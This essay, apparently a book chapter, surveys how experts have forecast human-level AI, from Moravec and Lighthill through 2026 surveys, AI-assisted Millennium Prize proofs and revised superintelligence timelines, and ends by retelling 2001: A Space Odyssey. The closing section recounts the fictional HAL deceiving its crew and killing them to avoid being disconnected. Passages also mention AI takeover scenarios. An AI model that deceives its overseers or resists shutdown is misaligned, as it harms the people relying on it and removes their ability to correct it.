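Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but has had very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find chess hard because they are bad at it, and they don't notice how hard it is to cross a cluttered room. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a member of the IBM team had to move its pieces.

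Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds University, told AFP in 2014 that full AI was many decades away at the current rate of progress, and "not in my lifetime certainly". He said robots had become much better at recognising things and handling language, but still did badly in open, messy places full of noise, movement and faces because they lacked the common sense needed to understand such places. In the same article, by Ingham and Mollard, Allan Tucker of Brunel University praised the four-legged robots of the American firm Boston Dynamics but pointed out that a person was still directing them.

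Moravec himself thought that perception needed enormous computing power but that this power would arrive on schedule, so he did not conclude that machines would take a very long time to catch up. One could also reply that a machine without hands could still surpass people at intellectual work, which is all Good's definition requires.

Researchers have made less progress on this obstacle than on most others. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but robots have improved much more slowly than programs that work with text. According to the robotics chapter of AAAI's report, nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. But the report's panel saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one and thought researchers might already have most of the necessary parts.

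### Computers were too slow

In 1998 Moravec estimated how much computing power a brain represents. He began with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size, matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Until about 1990, AI researchers mostly used computers that ran about a million per second, a hundred million times too few. This would explain why their programs came nowhere near human ability, even if their ideas were good.

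John McCarthy, who named the field, disagreed. He thought computers had already been fast enough thirty years earlier, if people had known how to program them. If he was right, faster machines would not bring human-level AI any closer. It depended instead on ideas that might take any length of time to find.

Brooks made a different objection in 2017, that people expect rising trends to last longer than they do. The memory of Apple's $400 iPod music player grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the doubling stopped because nobody needed more, and the largest iPhone that year had 256.

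There was always demand for more computing power for AI. A single specialised processor now does about a quadrillion simple operations a second, roughly ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, and companies train models on many thousands of these processors. His estimate is crude because he extrapolated from the retina, which may not be typical of the brain. But slow hardware is no longer a reason to expect decades of delay. McCarthy's view that 1970s computers were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them, also looks less plausible now, because the methods that worked need far more computing power than anyone had then.

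### Earlier promises had failed

In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much of British science. He wrote that no part of the field had yet produced the "major impact" that had been promised. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100 possibilities after two steps and 10 billion after ten, so methods that work on small test problems fail on real ones. Britain then stopped funding most of its AI research.

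McCarthy replied in a review of the report that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that much of their work consisted of finding ways round it. He also complained that Lighthill judged AI only as a contribution to automation or to the study of the brain, and not as the study of intelligence in its own right. His objections had some merit, but Simon's ten-year forecasts from 1957 had still expired. The forecasters' honesty was already in dispute. In 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long draft reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and in a chapter called "Liars?" he asked whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties.

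Denning and Lewis count two collapses in AI funding, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* reported that nearly all the AI firms of the 1980s were "dead and gone". It also quoted a joke from that decade: "If it works, it's not AI." In 2014 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford wrote that predictions of AI within 15 to 25 years had "littered the field" since 1956 and that none had come true.

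Such a record is a good reason to distrust the people who made the predictions. It is less useful for setting a date. Suppose sixty years have passed without success, and one knows nothing else. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the chance of another m years without success as

61 / (61 + m).

This falls to one half when m is 61, so the rule puts the 50% date 61 years away. But the rule treats every year as an equal attempt. If the effort that goes into AI doubles every ten years, the next ten years contain about as much effort as all previous years combined. Applying the rule to effort instead of years, with the same record of failure, puts the 50% date about ten years away.

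The collapses also changed what experts were willing to say. According to the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report, the field had over-promised, so it learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Many machine-learning researchers would not call their work artificial intelligence. Some of the late dates experts gave in surveys may therefore reflect professional caution as much as knowledge of the obstacles.

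Another reason for doubt by 1999 was that nobody seemed to want a general machine. Rob Kling, who organised a symposium on intelligent machines at Indiana University that March, told the Los Angeles Times that industry paid for machines that did specific, limited jobs. Twenty years later, Crossley and Kaplan agreed that the field was not giving priority to a flexible, general system. This was a fair description of most AI work, but it quickly stopped being true. According to *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), investors had spent about half a trillion dollars by early 2025 on the idea that bigger models would lead to AGI.

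### Current methods would not be enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on scaling, wrote that pure scaling had failed. Scaling means making a model larger and training it with more data and computing power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025).

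AAAI's survey, published in March 2025, seemed to show that most researchers agreed. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

Press coverage overstated the result in two ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the question was about language models, though it covered every current approach. News reports also gave the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% robots, so the 76% may well come from a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

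The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists more specific reasons given by the panel of 24 researchers behind the report. Models were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked a person's organised memory of past events. They were also weak at working out causes and dealing with the physical world.

Members of the panel disagreed about whether people overestimated or underestimated AI. Brooks, who chaired the chapter on how perceptions of AI compare with reality, told Gizmodo in *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that public discussion was too ready to accept the hype. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired another chapter, told the same reporter that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged a year or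 two behind the technology.

Events since then have not settled whether scaling alone would have been enough, because developers also trained models to reason at length before answering, gave them tools and had them work in teams. Even if the 76% were right about scaling, their answer gave no reason to expect a long wait, because the survey question did not ask for a date and developers could go beyond the methods of early 2025.

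In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the results omits those factors, but the forecasts it includes show where the panel expected the delay. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably about twenty years before AGI. Slow progress in robotics cannot explain that gap, because the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work. But the definition covers every desk job, so a single one that AI could not do would be enough to delay the date.

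Tetlock and Karger (2025) reported earlier, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel apparently expected AI to achieve spectacular results in one subject well before it became competent in all of them, which is the gap Winikoff describes.

### "We do not know how" is not a date

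People who discuss these obstacles often run together three claims:

- we do not know how to build such a machine;
- it will take decades;
- it need not concern us now.

All three claims appear in Winikoff's 2017 newspaper article. He wrote that general AI is "Really hard", cited the AI Impacts survey's estimate of 45 years until human-level machines, and concluded that it was not time to sound the alarm about superintelligence. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

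The fact that no one knows how to build a machine more intelligent than its builders shows that it is decades away only if unknown things usually take decades to discover, and sometimes they take a day. Dafoe and Russell give the best-known case in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Inventors can be just as wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

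These examples are memorable because they are extreme, and many problems have stayed unsolved. Knowing how something works does not mean it will be built soon either, so how much people know about a method is a poor guide to how long it will take. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the sun, and nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

A list of the abilities machines lack isn't enough to predict when they will gain them. Suppose machines lack four abilities, and researchers working on any one of them have a 10% chance of success each year, so each takes ten years on average. If they have to find the four one after another, the average wait is 40 years. If separate groups work on all four at once, it is about 20 years. If a single discovery provides all four, it is 10 years. The same list is consistent with all three waits, and in practice nobody knows the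 yearly chance of success.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, names several breakthroughs that AGI still needs, yet expects it soon. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, found this incongruous and could not see what would justify such confidence. The complaint is reasonable, but a confident forecast that AGI is several decades away needs just as much justification. The critic sensibly suggested asking people to forecast each missing ability separately.

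### "Decades away" is not "no concern"

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, relied on the step from the second claim to the third. In March 2016, AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for contributions usually sustained over at least ten years. The text, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. This was followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered.

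| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the fellows gave answers in that category. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, but the question did not mention threats. The most popular answer also covered everything from 26 years to thousands, so we can learn little from it about when the fellows expected superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the same figures would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

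Stuart Russell of Berkeley was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", but he still thought the danger was worth working on. He and Allan Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change. Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data, that his poll had provided such data, and that time would tell.

Fifteen months before the poll, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued that safety research should begin early because it would need several decades, even though the article put human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. If such machines are forty years away and the preparation takes thirty, the research can wait at most ten years. The machines could also arrive well before the date by which they are 50% likely. If the chance is a steady 3% a year, that date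 is 23 years away, but there is a 14% chance that they arrive within the first five years.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, and the report's panel of 17 thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. The panel also thought that a race of superhuman robots was probably not possible, a much bolder claim that needs a different argument. Etzioni and Brooks served on both this panel and AAAI's panel in 2025, so these well-known expert statements are less independent than they look.

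Better arguments for the third claim don't depend on a date. Brooks argued in 2017 that superintelligence would not take people by surprise, because less capable machines would come first and people would learn from living with them. This is persuasive if progress is gradual and people correct their mistakes in time, which Wiener had doubted in 1960. Winikoff argued that alarm about superintelligence distracts people from present problems such as automation. That could be true even if superintelligence were close. He also compared superintelligence to cats developing telepathy, and separated such speculative risks from those known to be possible, usually because they have happened before. But by that standard, nuclear weapons were a speculative risk until 1945.

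Machines can also greatly affect society before they match people at everything. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040, ten years before the experts' median date for AGI.

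## How the forecasts compare with events

Most people who predicted a date for human-level AI did not find out how accurate they were, because the date had not yet come. By 2012, enough of these dates had passed for a first check. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reviewed 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

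### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability forecast, and the median answer in a survey. A poll of 67 computer scientists therefore had the same weight as one journalist's guess.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The one clear pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who chooses that range predicts something important within most people's lifetimes, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong until the forecaster's career is nearly over. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within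 five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet never said who was an expert. It recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one of the categories was "expert authority", which seems to mean an expert opinion given without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a list of experts. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Both authors accept the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by what they did:

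| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed, though each was small. The table cannot show which group was more accurate, because nobody knew the right answer in 2012. The sample is also biased. MIRI, the research institute whose staff assembled the collection of forecasts, points out that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to say so in public.

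Any review of this kind is also biased toward finding that forecasts were too optimistic, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early. In 2012, a reviewer could see that a forecast that it would arrive in 1990 was wrong, but could not yet test a forecast of 2090.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor results has held up better than their comparison of experts. Research on judgement shows that experts do well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. People predicting a machine that has never existed can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the question into smaller ones that could be answered sooner. Forecasters have since made many such predictions, and the predicted dates can be too late as well as too early.

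### From too early to too late

The founders of the field expected progress too soon. Herbert Simon predicted in a speech that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also expected machines to be able to do every kind of work a person can by 1980, and they still cannot.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did much better. They predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasts from the summer 2022 survey were less accurate. Respondents expected it to be years before machines could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searched questions better than an expert, but language models were doing both within months.

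Forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast for several tests with the best score at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the best score was 72.6%. Their largest error was on a test of hacking skill, where they underestimated the best score by 20 percentage points.

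The errors grew in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

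Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected a score of 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion by 1967 (made in 1957) | 1997 | Too early |
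| FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 (made in August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Models complete 3.4-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too late |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Too late |
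| AI solves a major open mathematics problem by about 2054 (made in December 2024) | September 2026 | Too late |

The figure for software tasks shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published the new figure before the survey closed.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had half expected it to slow down again. He had also thought of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points, when early scores tend to grow by a constant factor. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 64% after two and a half years. Someone who saw it go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would predict 12%.

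These misses all concern the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them. Forecasters were also right about employment and economic output, which matter more to most people than any test score. Todd, like most others, had expected no large effect on either by late 2026, and he found none.

Some recent forecasts were too early. The best-known is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. For instance, the scenario had models fixing 85% of the problems in a standard software test by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had called 2027 the most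 likely year, not the median, and the most likely year can still have less than an even chance.

Bolder public claims were less accurate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled predictions. Four were wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its list is a poor guide to forecasters' general accuracy.

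### The proofs of autumn 2026

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054, later than the 2050 in the previous survey. Such problems include the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

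Experts expected progress too late, and they also disagreed with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of the LEAP experts thought AI had at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or lower. According to Todd, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that mathematics would progress rapidly, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd himself saw only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

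OpenAI announced the first one on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the AI Impacts survey. The survey's median forecast of 2054 still allowed for it to happen this early. An even chance over 30 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, if the chance is the same every year. But when something forecasters thought so unlikely happens, that is good evidence that something was wrong with their view of progress.

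The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the solution showed these equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can, in theory, develop infinite values in a finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Together, that is about 880,000 hours, or a century of continuous work. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. The computing cost at least $10 million, and OpenAI said it would not seek the prize.

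The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts higher. A formula called the logarithmic integral, written li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For every x from 2,657 upwards, the hypothesis implies that

| primes up to x − li(x) | < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, so it is out by 130. The hypothesis guarantees an error of less than 550.

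Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof seems to have involved more human direction than the Navier–Stokes project did. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

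The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. There is no version that a person could follow. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People now know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why. Wiener expected builders to lose track of how their machines reach conclusions, but he did not foresee that another program could confirm the result for them.

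These were the most famous results among many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI or by people relying heavily on it. In the summer of 2025, the news had been that AI could match the world's best high-school students. Mathematics tests also became too easy. The best models scored so high on FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, that their scores hardly distinguished them. This saturation came sooner than Todd had expected.

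Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They argued that people can predict steady work fairly well, which is why video games usually appear close to their planned release dates, but that a proof needs an insight, and nobody knows when one will come. The OpenAI project makes the distinction between steady work and insight look less sharp. Ten thousand agents can try a great many ideas in four days, and if mathematicians or programs can recognise a valid proof, finding the right idea depends partly on how many are tried. We would expect this from Ashby's account of intelligence as selection.

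Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Experts may not be as wrong about other subjects, since few of them have such a reliable test of success.

### Where machines still fall short

Epoch AI wrote some of the hardest mathematics tests in existence. AI models now pass them but have had more trouble with the work of Epoch's staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standard expected of a human colleague. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. In October, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

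A second round in November covered six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch AI's index of test results are almost the same. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a machine meant to improve itself by choosing among its own results.

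This is a small test at one organisation, and people may grade a machine harshly when it does their own jobs. It is still better evidence about employment than most benchmarks. According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks overstate machines' abilities because their designers favour tasks that are easy to mark and often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. If the two rounds are comparable, though, the best average rose by 17 points in about three weeks, so the shortfall may not last.

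AI models' skills vary even between subjects that people do entirely on a computer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematics tests but only 164 on one for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, rather than AGI, because its skills are uneven. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. Even within this narrower range, he found parts of many tasks where the model was well below human level.

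### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to bring their dates forward within two weeks. The most detailed revision came on 10 November from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

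- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Everyone on the team now expects the first in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, gave an SAR even odds of arriving by the end of 2028.

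They began by working out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had guessed about 80%, and 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 if the causes multiply each other (2^0.8 = 1.74). Three months earlier, even the fastest version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of that figure by November. They then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
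|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because they rely on about the same year of progress and much of their data comes from one company. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's share. Eli Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their earlier dates had moved the other way. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected coding, an easier milestone, to be fully automated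 in 2029, and Lifland expected this in the early 2030s.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also complains that people use "timelines" for different things, including when a machine gains some ability, when people can no longer change course, and when AI is visibly in charge.

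Mowshowitz warns that a small change in the rate of an accelerating process can change the forecast date a lot. Suppose an SAR requires some ability to grow tenfold. That would take 13 months if the ability doubles every four months, 20 months if it doubles every six, and 40 months if it doubles every year. A forecaster with only a year of data can easily mistake one of these rates for another.

Many people remain sceptical, and some test results support their doubts. In a typical run of the AI Futures model that matches METR's estimate, machines equal a median researcher's judgement by September 2026. But when Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between research proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers much less often than another researcher would have. Hong's findings about reused ideas and first attempts also suggest that machines' judgement is still weak. If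 judgement is what limits progress, and machines have less of it than the AI Futures model assumes, an SAR is further off than 2027. Others doubt that success in tests will carry over to ordinary work, since AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its test scores.

Some researchers have said in advance what would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from about August 2025 in which coding ability was the most common answer. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes, enough to rewrite most of a widely used machine-learning library. Others mentioned AI completing 40-hour tasks or making researchers ten times as productive. The Riemann proof has 17 million correct lines, but Lean rejects faulty steps as the proof is written, and software libraries have no equivalent check.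 Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. A determined sceptic could still argue that neither the coding milestone nor the productivity milestone has been fully met.

### Why one group says 2027 and another 2050

In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This differs from the AI Futures Project's forecast for an SAR partly because the definitions differ. An SAR has to be good at only one profession, whereas LEAP's AGI must be able to do every desk job at a limited price, be on sale, and convince more than half the panel that it qualifies. A machine used only inside a laboratory could therefore meet the AI Futures Project's definition years before it met LEAP's.

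TED-AI is a closer match, but its definition makes the gap harder to explain. TED-AI has to beat the top experts at virtually everything, while LEAP's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile, on 90% of tasks. TED-AI therefore has the stricter definition but the earlier date. LEAP's requirements about price, sale and agreement might delay its date by a few years, but hardly by two decades.

The forecasts also differ in the scenarios they cover. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown. LEAP's panel had to consider all possibilities, including a ban or a war, so some of its later dates may reflect expected delays rather than doubts about the technology.

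LEAP's survey closed before the Navier–Stokes solution, the Riemann proof and METR's assessment, any of which might have changed the panel's answers, but its members usually change their forecasts only slightly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Kokotajlo, by contrast, moved his date by a year or more in three months. Unless the panel reacts quite differently to the autumn's news, its next median will still be much later than 2027.

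The groups also work differently. The AI Futures Project is a handful of people who have chosen to study rapid progress, and they extend measured trends using a model in which AI speeds up AI research. LEAP takes the median answer from a much larger panel, whose members can reason however they like. Surveys have weaknesses too, because the wording can move the answer by decades and turning replies into a single curve requires choices (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues also caution that the people they survey are experts in AI, not in forecasting. But LEAP includes people chosen for their forecasting record, and their date of 2047 is nearly as late.

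The remaining disagreement is about what happens after machines become good at AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect these machines to improve themselves quickly until they can do every other desk job as well. The panel's dates make sense only if that improvement is slow, perhaps because experiments take time or because some jobs depend on skills that no one knows how to test. Someone who holds that view can fully accept METR's estimate and still forecast 2050.

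## HAL 9000 compared with real computers

Forecasters still disagree about when a single machine will be able to do every kind of mental work. HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a much older picture of such a machine. HAL says in the film that it became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1992. The year is 1997 in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film. In *2001 Double Take*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1997) guesses that Kubrick wanted HAL to be nearly nine years old when it died, to make the death sadder. He thinks Clarke saw that nobody would send a nine-year-old computer on the most important space mission in history.

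### The story

HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on an eighteen-month voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL steers the ship, keeps the sleepers alive, plays chess with Poole and talks to both men in a calm, friendly voice. It then reports that the AE-35 unit, a part that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, is about to fail. Bowman fetches the unit and finds nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL made a mistake.

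The two men shut themselves in a pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole next goes outside, HAL uses a pod to kill him. While Bowman is out trying to rescue him, HAL turns off the sleepers' life support and then refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman has left his helmet behind, but he blasts his way in through the emergency airlock and removes the modules of HAL's brain one by one. HAL pleads with him, says it is afraid, and ends by singing "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly.

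### Why HAL kills the crew

The film leaves HAL's motives open, but the novel explains them, and LitCharts' study guide *2001* quotes the main passage. HAL's makers designed it to report information truthfully, but it had orders to hide from Bowman and Poole that the voyage's real purpose was to investigate alien intelligence. Concealing the truth gave it a sense of "what, in a human being, would have been called guilt", and the strain led to the false report about the AE-35 unit. According to LitCharts, HAL might still have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it, which it took to mean death.

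Clarke's sequel, *2010*, gives a colder explanation. HAL in effect had three instructions:

- tell the crew the truth;
- keep the purpose of the mission from the crew;
- complete the mission.

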